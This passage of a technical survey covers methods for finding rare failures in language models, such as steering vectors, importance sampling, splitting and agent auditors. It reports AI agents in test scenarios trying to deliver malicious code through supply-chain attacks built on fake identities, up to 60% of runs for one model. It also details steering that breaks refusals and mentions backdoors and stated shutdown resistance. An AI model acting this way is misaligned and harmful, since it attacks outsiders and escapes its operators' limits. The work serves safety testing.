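The biggest objection to maximizing growth is that a large change isn't necessarily harmful. In the toy system, the harmful direction came second, and a harmful direction could also come near the bottom of the ranking. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied the last step of ten open models, where the unembedding matrix turns the final activations into a raw score for every token. Xu took the 5% of directions that this matrix amplifies least and replaced the activations' components along them with average values. This changed the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

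Probabilities depend mainly on the differences between the scores of the few most plausible tokens. Suppose a model is evenly split between "cup" and "glass". Raising the score of "cup" by 0.1 and lowering the score of "glass" by 0.1 moves the score vector a distance of 0.14 and changes the probabilities to 55% and 45%. Raising the scores of 1,000 absurd words by 1 each moves the vector a distance of 32 and leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. Xu found that the least-amplified directions account for much of the difference between the leading tokens.

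Growth can still be a useful measure. Xu compared the least-amplified directions with random ones, not with the most-amplified ones. Over most of the ranking, a direction's effect on the probabilities was roughly proportional to its effect on the scores, so strongly amplified directions still mattered. Depending on the model, the least-amplified directions had a larger effect than random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents. The unembedding is also a single linear step, while Power Steering measures growth across many layers, where small differences can grow.

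A tester can avoid part of the problem by measuring growth in the output probabilities, as *FishBack* does. But that measure still gives little weight to very unlikely words, including harmful ones.

The results above suggest that useful directions often rank near the top but not at the very top, which is a reason to test a dozen or more per pair of layers. Hardly anyone has looked at lower-ranked directions, so it is unclear how often those are useful.

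### Could any prompt do the same?

A failure that appears only when someone edits the activations may not matter to a developer whose users can only enter prompts. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces the activations of a steered model.

A model accepts a finite number of prompts, each of which produces one set of activations. These are isolated points in a continuous space, so adding a vector to one of them will almost never land exactly on another. The proof uses the squared distance between the steered activations of one prompt and the ordinary activations of another. This distance is a smooth function of the model's weights that must be either zero for all weights or nonzero for almost all of them. Weights can be constructed for which it isn't zero, so it is nonzero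 for almost all weights. Even if someone designs a vector to produce a match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

The proof covers random and contrastive vectors, and the same reasoning would probably apply to growth-maximizing ones. But the proof only concerns whether a prompt can reproduce the steered activations exactly. It holds even for a vector a billionth as long as the activations, which would have no practical effect. A tester needs to know whether a prompt can bring the activations close enough to cause the same failure, and Mishra and colleagues leave that to future work.

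Their experiments are more informative about this, though they used only three models, each with about 1 billion parameters or fewer. The steered activations were far from those any token would have produced in the same position. When the researchers picked the nearest token at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, to which the model gave its usual answer.

In another test, they put up to 64 examples of compliance before a harmful request. With 32 or more, the Llama model often complied, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. A prompt can therefore cause the same failure as steering through different activations. If the tester wants to know whether the safeguard can fail, it may not matter that no prompt reproduces the perturbation.

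The two kinds of attack can also give very different results. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist attacks on its activations. Steering made it comply with harmful requests 91% of the time, but forcing its answers to begin with "Here" never did. The "Here" attack succeeded 77% to over 99% of the time on six ordinary models. A high success rate for steering therefore doesn't show that users could get the same behavior through prompts, although a different prompt might still work on the resistant model.

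The best reply to the reachability objection is that the two rates may still be related. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 64 versions of Llama-3-8B to forget hazardous biology and added a similar public model. They tested all 65 with five attacks that changed the prompt and six that changed the activations or weights. Models that were more vulnerable to attacks on their activations also tended to be more vulnerable to the best prompt attack.

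Che and colleagues compare this to testing a building under loads greater than it will ever carry. The approach worked best when they briefly retrained the weights. This usually recovered more of the forgotten knowledge than any prompt did, so it gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, erring on the high side. After one model was made to forget, it answered 24% of the biology questions correctly. The best prompt attack raised that to 38%, and the best attack on its activations or weights raised it to 71%, about the same as its original score.

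All these attacks aimed directly at the forgotten knowledge or at general retraining, so the same correlation may not hold for vectors chosen by growth. A tester could check this across a set of models in the same way.

### Revealed or created?

An intervention might also create a behavior that the model would never have shown without it. With enough freedom, an optimizer can make even an untrained network output a chosen sentence, so that output isn't evidence of anything the network had learned. Growth maximization is less open to this criticism than adversarial search because it doesn't aim at any particular output.

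The planted backdoors are the clearest case of a perturbation revealing existing behavior, because a random disturbance would be very unlikely to produce the exact behavior that Mack had trained into the model. The arithmetic vector also seems to correspond to something the model already uses. On arithmetic prompts, the unmodified activations had a component along this vector 3.7 times as large as along a random direction, compared with 0.6 times on word problems without mathematics. But for another vector that improved arithmetic, this ratio was highest on the non-mathematical problems, so the check doesn't always identify a specific ability.

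There is also evidence that interventions can damage safeguards without hitting a direction specific to them. Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 directions that an interpretability tool had linked to specific concepts, and 817 of them broke the model's refusal of at least one harmful request. The most effective directions were linked to harmless concepts, such as brand identity or giving a list of options, and those the researchers checked had almost no overlap with the known refusal direction. The researchers suggest that steering disrupts how the model arrives at a refusal, rather than suppressing a refusal it has already reached.

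A vector with a clear meaning can still impair the model. One of Mack's MELBO vectors made Qwen-14B-Chat interpret many kinds of questions as being about Minecraft, but the steered model gave wrong advice about taming wolves in the game, a question the unmodified model answered correctly. If a steered model states something false, the tester should check whether the vector has disrupted the model's memory before treating the answer as deception.

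How much it matters that steering may have produced the behavior depends on the failure. If a steered model writes a phishing email, it already had the ability to write one, and the test shows that its refusal is easy to disrupt. If a steered model says that it would resist shutdown, the vector may have created the preference as well as the statement. The tester could then look for an ordinary prompt that elicits the same behavior, and be more cautious about the result if they don't find one.

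### Small models and hand-picked prompts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Mack and Turner tried a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and got similar results with the same settings, but they fitted the transcoder to a single prompt and judged the results informally by reading answers. The largest commercial models have had far more safety training, and outsiders can't compute their Jacobians.

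There are few prompts, and most were chosen because the model had an obvious alternative answer. Mack's refusal results come from one request, and the original experiment used a nonstandard chat format. A partial repeat with the standard format was encouraging. One of the first four vectors weakened refusal, and another brought up Minecraft.

Selecting a vector is a bigger problem for anyone using these methods to find unknown failures. Finding a direction doesn't require judging the model's answers, but most of the best results came from computing many vectors and keeping the one that scored highest on a known task. For refusal, the score was a preference for "Sure" over "Sorry", and for arithmetic it was the number of correct answers. Someone looking for a failure nobody has thought of has no such score, and has to read the answers or ask another model to point out anything strange.

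## How can a search aimed at failures still yield their true probability?

A steering vector or an adversarial prompt can make a rare failure common, but the resulting failure rate is not the rate in ordinary use. To recover the ordinary rate, the tester has to know how much the intervention changed each answer's probability. Several methods track that change, so the tester can collect many failures and still estimate how rare they are.

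### Importance sampling

Suppose a harmful answer has probability 0.0001 in the real model and 0.2 in a steered version. The steered model gives the answer 2,000 times as often as the real model, so the tester counts each occurrence as 1/2,000 of a failure, or 0.0005. If 500 samples from the steered model include 100 harmful answers, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, the true value. With 500 samples from the real model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

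This technique is called importance sampling, and the steered model is the proposal distribution. If p(o) is an answer's probability in the real model and q(o) its probability under the proposal, the estimate from k sampled answers is

(1/k) × sum of B(o) × p(o)/q(o) over the k answers,

where B(o) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased because q cancels. An answer turns up with probability q(o) and then counts for p(o)/q(o), so on average it contributes p(o). The tester gets both probabilities by multiplying next-word probabilities along the answer.

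In the example, the typical error is about 9%. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million answers to match that, 2,500 times as many as steered sampling. The savings are much smaller with a real model, because it can give many different harmful answers and steering doesn't make them all more likely by the same factor.

Suppose the total probability of 0.0001 is split evenly between two harmful answers, and steering makes only one of them common.

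| Harmful answer | Probability in the real model | Probability in the steered model | Weight | Expected number in 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00005 | 0.2 | 0.00025 | 100 |
| B | 0.00005 | 0.000001 | 50 | 0.0005 |

In 1,999 tests out of 2,000, answer B never appears and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true value. In the remaining test, B appears once and the estimate is about 0.1, 1,000 times the true value. The average over all the tests is correct, which is all "unbiased" means. If the steered model could never give answer B, even the average would be wrong.

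A tester who runs a single test will probably not notice the problem. The results contain about 100 equally weighted failures, which looks like a precise measurement, and nothing in them shows that an answer is missing.

### Making an unsafe copy of the model

Angell and colleagues built their proposal in four steps, which reduce this risk without removing it:

1. **Steering.** They make a contrastive steering vector from unsafe and safe examples and add it with adjustable strength. For harmful requests, they use the refusal direction.
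2. **Mixing.** At each word, they blend the steered model's probabilities with the real model's. If the real model contributes 20%, every answer it could give remains possible, and no single word can multiply the weight by more than five.
3. **Switching back.** The steered model writes only the beginning of the answer and the real model writes the rest. After the switch the two probabilities are the same, so the remaining words don't affect the weight.
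4. **Choice of proposal.** They search automatically for the best steering strength, blend and switching point.

Switching back to the real model matters because an answer's weight is the product of one factor per word. If the logarithm of each factor varies independently by about 0.2, the weights of 200-word answers typically vary by a factor of 17 in either direction. If the switch happens after ten words, they typically vary by a factor of less than two.

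The ideal proposal would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the real model. Every answer would then have a weight equal to the true failure rate, so a single sample would be enough. Building this proposal requires already knowing which answers are harmful and how likely each one is, so Angell and colleagues approximate it. They sample answers to 10% of the requests under random settings, weight the harmful ones back to their real frequencies, and pick the settings that make those answers most likely. They then use the same settings for every request.

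On the 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 proposal samples per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 real-model samples. Across the experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for similar accuracy. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but these can be less like the ones the real model would give. In a comparison of several steering strengths using 500 samples, the automatically chosen proposal had the smallest error for every model.

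The researchers also tested the method on sycophancy and made-up facts, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each. It worked for both but helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer.

The comparison on harmful requests is weakest for the rarest failures, because 10,000 direct samples often miss a failure with probability 0.0001, and the comparison leaves out requests with no observed failure. The method also requires access to the model's parameters. Angell and colleagues suggest extending it to models that reason before answering, but the importance weight would then usually have to cover the reasoning as well as the answer. The added text would probably make the importance weights more uneven.

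### Moving gradually towards rare answers

Dorman and Gillman use a series of proposals, each favoring rare answers a little more than the one before. They multiply the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its score. Suppose 99% of answers score 0, 0.99% score 1 and 0.01% score 2. Multiplying by 10 for each point, then rescaling so that the probabilities add to 1, raises the share of answers that score 2 from 0.01% to 0.9%. Multiplying by 100 for each point raises it to 34%.

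No model produces answers with exactly these altered probabilities, so the researchers generate such answers by repeatedly editing text. They cut the current text at some point, have the original model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favors the desired scores. They then combine the samples from all the proposals and undo the known factors that altered the probabilities, which recovers the original ones.

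Their test used TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and counted text as a failure if a standard readability formula rated it hard to read. They generated about as much text as 4.2 million directly sampled stories contain, and could measure probabilities orders of magnitude below any that direct sampling detected. The least readable stories were often nonsense, such as a character's name ending in dozens of repetitions of "ru", but the model gave such text a fairly high probability once the repetition had begun.

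Some estimates for the rarest stories changed by almost their own size when the researchers used only half of each run, so these estimates are probably right only to within an order of magnitude. The basic form of the method needs only the model's answers, so an outside tester could use it if the interface lets the model continue a partial text. The score must rise gradually, because a judge that gives almost every answer a zero gives the search no direction to move in.

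### Splitting

A tester can also measure a tiny probability by breaking the event into stages that are each fairly common. Suppose a failure has five stages. The tester starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 pass the first stage. The tester copies those until there are 1,000 again, lets them continue independently, and repeats the process at each stage. If about a tenth pass each time, the estimated probability of the failure is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

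The splitting estimate takes about 5,000 partial runs. The same number of complete, independent runs would have a 5% chance of containing at least one failure. Under ideal conditions, the splitting estimate has a typical error of 21%. Direct sampling would need about 2.2 million runs to match that. The real error is larger because copies of one run share their early history, so they provide less information than independent runs.

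Climate scientists use splitting to study heatwaves that are too rare to appear in ordinary simulations. They run many copies of a climate model, and every few days they duplicate the runs in which the region has been hottest and drop some of the cooler ones. They track the weights to work out how often such a heatwave would really occur. Copies of a deterministic climate model would stay identical, so the scientists give each one a tiny perturbation, which grows chaotically until the copies diverge. Copies of a language model's partial answer diverge without a perturbation because the software draws each new word at random.

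The stages can also be levels of severity. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a prompt triggers an extremely long answer, which wastes computing power. They start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the longest answers. They then make small random changes to those prompts until they have 1,000 again, rejecting any change that makes the answer shorter than the current threshold.

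For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the threshold rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then to 8,118, and then to the target of 20,000. A tenth of the prompts passed each of the first three levels, and 33.5% of the final set reached the target, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries through the ordinary API; direct sampling with the same number would have found about one such answer. For GPT-5.4 the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of its longest answers, hidden reasoning used up the entire limit, so the user would have received no text.

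These rates apply to a very artificial set of prompts. Each prompt consists of 40 tokens that a formula uses random numbers to pick from the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude, and replacing the surrogate changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the figures for comparing models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often users would see the problem.

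### Weighted Ensemble

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply splitting to answers while the model is still writing them. The method dates from 1996, when researchers introduced it to simulate proteins binding to each other. It works as follows:

1. Start N empty answers, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the unmodified model extend every answer by a fixed number of tokens.
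3. Sort the partial answers into groups.
4. Decide how many copies each group will get. Draw that many from the group at random, in proportion to weight, and divide the group's total weight equally among them.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of the harmful ones.

For example, suppose 100 partial answers each have a weight of 0.01 and ten of them look suspicious. If the tester gives 50 places to each group, the ten suspicious answers become 50 copies with a weight of 0.002 each. The 90 ordinary answers shrink to 50 with a weight of 0.018 each. Half of the remaining computation goes to the suspicious answers, but they still represent 10% of the probability.

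The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups. Let v be the chance that a partial answer will end up harmful if the model simply continues. Before step 4, a group with total weight W contributes the sum of w × v over its members to the expected result, where w is each member's weight. In step 4 the tester draws n copies, each of which picks a given member with probability w/W and receives a weight of W/n. The expected contribution afterwards is

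n × (W/n) × sum of (w/W) × v = sum of w × v,

the same as before. The original model writes every word, so extending the answers doesn't change the expected result either.

Grouping does affect the size of the error. If a group mixes promising and hopeless partial answers, the random draw may throw away the promising ones. Ideally, everything in a group would have the same v, but nobody knows v, and the judge's score is a poor substitute when an answer has barely begun. Liu and colleagues therefore group early partial answers by the similarity of the model's activations and switch to the judge's score later.

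Liu and colleagues compared several ways of grouping on a prompt in which a girl finds a strange cabinet in her living room. The failure was a toxic story from TinyStories-33M, a larger relative of the model that Dorman and Gillman used. They ran each method 40 times with different random numbers and a limit of 14,336 samples per run. A method's gain is the number of direct samples needed to match its accuracy, divided by the number of samples it used. Liu and colleagues report gains only for their own method, so the gains for the other two methods in the table were calculated with the same formula.

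| Method | Average estimate, per million stories | Spread between runs, per million | Runs that returned zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 12.9 | 20.0 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 18.6 | 47.9 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 21.4 | 70.0 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampling | 16.7 | 37.2 | 10.9% | 0.62 |
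| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 13.7 | 43.1 | 12.5% | 0.47 |

The last method comes from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024). It resembles splitting, but it first learns to predict which partial texts are likely to end in the target behavior, then uses those predictions to guide text generation.

With random groups, the method returned zero in 91% of runs. It is still unbiased because a few very high estimates balance the zeros. But random grouping did worse than direct sampling, which would have returned zero about 84% of the time with the same budget.

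A search can find many failures and still estimate their probability poorly. When Liu and colleagues grouped stories by score alone, 97% of the final stories were toxic, but the estimates were less accurate than those from direct sampling. Most of those stories probably descended from a few early ones, so they provided much less information than the same number of independent stories would have.

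The best grouping more than halved the number of samples needed, a modest reduction that is probably overstated because it comes from the best of several groupings on one prompt. Its average estimate was also the closest of the five to the reference value of 12.4 per million, but this is weak evidence that it is more accurate. The reference comes from about a million direct samples containing only about 13 toxic stories, so it could easily be off by a quarter.

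Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with five runs of 1,024 samples each. Their method came closer to the reference rate than importance sampling did for disinformation, harassment and illegal goods. However, the disinformation and harassment failures were fairly common, with rates of 2.6% and 3.8%. Direct sampling with the same budget would have given about the same spread between runs for disinformation and a smaller one for harassment. The method's spread was clearly smaller only for illegal goods, where the failure rate was 0.25% and the spread was less than half of direct sampling's.

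### Why importance sampling did worse here

Angell and colleagues reported a 10- to 20-fold saving, but in the cabinet test their method needed more samples than direct sampling. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

Angell and colleagues tested chat models, where steering against the refusal direction makes the model give harmful answers that it could already write. But TinyStories-33M has no safety training to undo. Steering made 45% of the sampled stories toxic, but they may not have been the kinds of toxic story that the model writes without steering, in which case their weights would vary widely.

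The two groups also measured accuracy differently. Angell and colleagues averaged the logarithm of the ratio between the estimate and the reference over many requests, so an estimate that is 100 times too high adds only moderately to the average. Liu and colleagues measured the spread between runs, which one such estimate can dominate. A method with a few enormous weights will therefore look much better on the logarithmic measure.

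Neither difference explains the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which both groups tested on harmful requests. The proposal itself seems to have been the problem. In the disinformation test, only 2.3% of the samples from importance sampling were harmful, compared with 2.6% from the real model. For harassment, the figures were 1.9% and 3.8%. The model steered to be unsafe was no more likely to misbehave than the original, so the steering was probably too weak or badly tuned for these prompts. These results are better evidence of how hard it is to set up a good proposal than of how well importance sampling works with one.

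Weighted Ensemble avoids that difficulty because it always samples from the original model. It is also more robust when the tester later changes the definition of failure. In one test, Liu and colleagues generated stories with the toxicity threshold set at 5, then lowered it to 3 and reused the same stories. The reference rate rose from 44 to 289 per million. The importance-sampling estimate, which had been within 3% of the reference, was now 58% too low because the proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The best Weighted Ensemble estimate was off by about 1%. This robustness would help a tester who revises a judge's instructions after reading its mistakes. Blending in enough of the real model should make importance sampling more robust to such changes too, though it would also produce fewer failures per sample.

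### When the input is rare

All this assumes that the tester can compute how much more likely the search made each failure, which is often impossible with rare prompts. An adversarial search returns a prompt that causes a failure, but usually not the probability q of finding that prompt, so the tester cannot divide by q.

Wu and Hilton estimate the true probability by turning Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that replaces one token at a time, into a random walk. A rule for accepting or rejecting replacements ensures that, in the long run, the walk visits each prompt in proportion to its ordinary probability times a known factor, which they can then correct for in the estimate. In a simpler version, they raise the probability of tokens that help produce the failure, treating each position separately.

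They compared these input searches with **activation extrapolation**, which doesn't need to find a prompt that causes the failure. Suppose an output requires two unusual events inside the model at once, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Among 65,536 random prompts, each event will happen six or seven times, but both together almost never will. If the two are independent, the tester can combine the first component of each prompt's activations with the second component of every other prompt's. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, enough to measure a probability of 1 in 100 million. The estimate will be wrong if the two events tend to occur together or to exclude each other.

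The test used three small models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as Python code or English words. Each target output was a single token with a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton estimated these true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method being tested could run the model 65,536 times.

Input search gave the best estimates. Changing each position separately worked better in the smaller models, while the random walk worked better in the larger ones, where combinations of tokens matter more. Activation extrapolation came next, and a simple bell-curve fit was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. But the searches often found no successful input and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton fitted a correction for this using other tokens whose true probabilities they knew,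 but a tester facing a new failure would not have such known probabilities.

They remain interested in activation extrapolation because a search can fail completely. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code, finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but that code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A model that behaved well in testing and misbehaved only on some unguessable signal would pose a similar problem for a search.

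*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) combines activation methods with splitting in a method called GA-AMLS. The method starts with artificial activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. It measures how far the target token's raw score falls below the highest score, keeps the activations that come closest, makes slightly changed copies of them, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions that pass each threshold. GA-AMLS avoids the difficult search over text, but the fitted distribution must be accurate far from typical activations. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to errors in that fit. The fitted distribution can also include activations that no prompt produces.

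On Wu and Hilton's test, GA-AMLS or activation extrapolation comes out ahead depending on how the score penalizes underestimates. One option is to square the error in powers of ten, which treats an estimate ten times too low the same as one ten times too high. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is now the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, one ten times too low costs 6.7, and zero costs infinity. The following table shows how two imaginary methods would fare.

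| Method | Average squared error, in powers of ten | Average Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 times too high | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 5 times too high or 5 times too low, equally often | 0.49 | 1.60 |

The second method is closer to the truth, but the first has the lower Itakura–Saito loss because it never underestimates. In the real comparison, GA-AMLS likewise beat activation extrapolation on the squared measure in all three models, but activation extrapolation had the lower Itakura–Saito loss because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone checking for catastrophic failures might prefer the method that tends to overestimate, while someone with limited time to investigate false alarms might prefer GA-AMLS.

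Estimates for the rarest tokens are hard to check. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the reference value may be off by half. The targets were also all single tokens from very small models, and predicting them is a very different task from estimating how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

### Extrapolating from a weakened model

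Instead of using weights, Pernice and Aranguri blend the real model with a deliberately weakened version, measure the failure rate in blends where failures are common, and extrapolate to the real model. Their experiment used Qwen 3 4B and a copy without the direction that controls refusal. For each new token, they add α times the real model's raw scores to (1 − α) times the weakened model's.

Once the failure rate was below about 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α increased. If the rate is 10% at α = 0.4, 1% at α = 0.6 and 0.1% at α = 0.8, extending the line to α = 1, which is the real model, gives 0.01%, so the tester doesn't have to observe a failure that rare.

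A simple case makes the straight line plausible. Suppose the model's first word is either "Sure" or "Sorry", and it complies only after "Sure". Blending the raw scores makes the log-odds of "Sure" follow an exact straight line in α. For small probabilities, the log-odds nearly equal the logarithm of the probability. In longer answers, compliance can depend on many words, so a straight line isn't guaranteed. Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold in other settings.

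They report that direct sampling needed up to 30 times as many answers to match their method, but this result is for ranking prompts, not estimating probabilities. Among HarmBench prompts that got no harmful answer in 100 tries, they measured how often each method ranked a prompt that got at least one in 100,000 tries above a prompt that got none. A method could do well on this test even if all its probabilities were ten times too high. The reduction in computation is also less than 30-fold, because both models have to run for every token of a blended answer.

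Extrapolation also beat a simple form of importance sampling that drew every answer from the weakened model. This form lacked the mixing, switching back and automatic tuning that Angell and colleagues used to keep the weights under control, so the result is weak evidence that extrapolation would beat their full method.

Extrapolation is more practical than importance sampling when the test is long or complicated. Importance sampling requires the probability of everything the model wrote, which becomes hard to work with over a long conversation. With extrapolation, the tester only needs to know whether each run failed. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the success of an entire automated attack over several turns could count as the failure.

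The method requires a weakened model in which the failure is common. Such a model is easy to make for failures to refuse, and developers often have earlier versions of a model with less safety training. But removing the refusal direction may not make a failure caused by a hidden backdoor more common, in which case there would be nothing to extrapolate from.

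## How are an AI agent's situations varied to expose rare failures?

An AI agent runs a command, reads the result, decides what to do next, and may repeat this for hours. Many of its serious failures also take several steps, so changing the first prompt covers only a small part of what could go wrong. The tester has to choose a whole path, meaning how users, tools and other people respond to the agent throughout the run. If each of 50 steps could turn out in ten ways, there are 10⁵⁰ paths.

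The effect of a small early change can also compound. If a failure requires five steps in sequence and the agent has a 10% chance of taking each next step, a misleading note at the start that raises each chance to 20% makes the failure 32 times as likely.

### The most likely path to a collision

Aviation engineers had to deal with this before language-model agents existed. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, looked for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid each other. In their simulator, an adversary controls the random parts of the environment, such as sensor noise or the other aircraft's movements. A probability model gives each disturbance x a probability p(x | s), where s is the current state. The adversary's reward has three parts:

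- log p(x | s) at every step;
- a fixed bonus R if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision;
- −d if it ends safely, where d is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.

The method treats disturbances at different steps as independent, so their log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole path. If R is large enough, the path with the highest total is the most likely one that ends in a collision. This applies the likelihood penalty from adversarial prompt search, with λ = 1, to a sequence of events. The −d term ranks safe encounters by how close they came to a collision, so the search can make progress before it finds a collision.

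Without the likelihood term, the search would return failures that nobody can do anything about. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment.

The reward is also higher for several small disturbances than for one large one. Suppose wind gusts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, their effects add up, and a total push of 4 over four steps causes a collision. A gust of size x lowers the log-probability by x²/2. A single gust of 4 lowers it by 8, while four gusts of 1 lower it by only 2, so the four small gusts are about 400 times as likely.

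Lee and colleagues search the paths with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences and spends more of its runs on branches that have scored well. Their version doesn't need to see the simulator's internal state. It controls only the random number generator, which lets it replay any encounter exactly. They also describe a variant that runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters in which only one fails. They used it to compare ACAS X with the older system it was meant to replace. A tester could use the same idea to find what a new version of an AI model does worse than the old one.

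*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found failures that were more likely to occur and needed less computation. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applied it to the software that predicts an aircraft's route. In one failure, a curved segment of the predicted route ran about 3 nautical miles past where it should have ended.

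The method doesn't estimate how often the system fails. The most likely path to a collision may account for only a tiny share of all collisions.

### Learning from weaker agents

Adaptive stress testing works best with a signal that shows how close the agent came to failing, such as the miss distance. Often the tester learns only whether the agent failed, and a good agent almost never fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues had this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) with a simulated humanoid that was supposed to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 attempts.

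Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often. Uesato and colleagues used the training records to teach a network to predict f(x), the chance of failure from starting situation x. They then drew many random starting situations, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest prediction, and repeated this until it failed. The humanoid typically fell after 33 attempts. Reusing the starting positions that had caused falls during training took about 10,000 attempts, so the predictor had done more than memorize those positions. In a driving simulator, where x is the shape of the track, the agent typically crashed after 5 attempts, compared with 1,000 for random tracks.

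The same predictor can help estimate the failure rate by importance sampling. Let π(x) be how often situation x really occurs, q(x) how often the tester runs it, and f(x) the probability that it causes a failure. The variance of the estimate depends on the sum of π(x)²f(x)/q(x), which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to π(x)√f(x). If two situations are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to cause a failure, the tester should run the riskier one ten times as often. A bad predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as it never predicts a failure probability of zero.

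This approach assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its predecessors' failures. A failure that requires skill may not appear in the records of less skilled versions. This is a serious limitation for language-model agents, because some of the worst things they do, such as breaking into a computer system, are beyond weaker models.

### Critical moments in a drive

Uesato and colleagues choose only where a run begins, while Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, also change what happens during the run. They train an adversary that controls the surrounding cars. Nearly all moments in a drive have no effect on whether the tested car crashes, so an adversary trained on every moment would learn mostly from noise. Feng, Sun and colleagues therefore remove the uneventful moments from the training data and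 join up the critical ones, such as another car cutting in. The surrounding cars learn to drive dangerously at those moments and normally the rest of the time.

Altering only a few moments per drive also keeps the importance weights manageable. Feng and colleagues tested a real self-driving car in simulated traffic on test tracks and found that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

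These gains depend on a good model of ordinary traffic, because the tester has to know how unlikely each dangerous maneuver is. For a language-model agent, the tester would have to estimate how often a maintainer ignores a message or a server returns a particular error.

### Auditors that make up the whole situation

For language-model agents, another language model can write the scenarios and simulate everything the agent interacts with. In Petri, released by Anthropic in October 2025, a model called the auditor starts from a written scenario (a seed), plays the user, and makes up the result of every command the agent runs. It can also return to an earlier point in the run and try something else. Bloom, Anthropic's other automated tester, starts from a description of a behavior instead. An auditor resembles the investigators that write single prompts, but it also has to keep a simulated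 environment consistent for hundreds of steps.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used an internal version of Petri to test whether agents would attack outsiders during a hacking exercise (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). A model wrote 100 scenarios, following instructions on which situations were likely to produce such attacks and what tools and computers such an exercise would involve. Most scenarios start mid-task, with a summary of failed attempts. In one, the agent has spent 19 hours and about 310,000 web requests on a firmware server without getting in. The suggested next steps do not mention attacking outsiders.

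A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that the real target uses. Agents that tried this usually researched the maintainer of an open-source project, wrote the malicious code, created a fake identity, persuaded the maintainer to accept a contribution and then delivered the code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the 100 scenarios on eight models, two to five times each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not.

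| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
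| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

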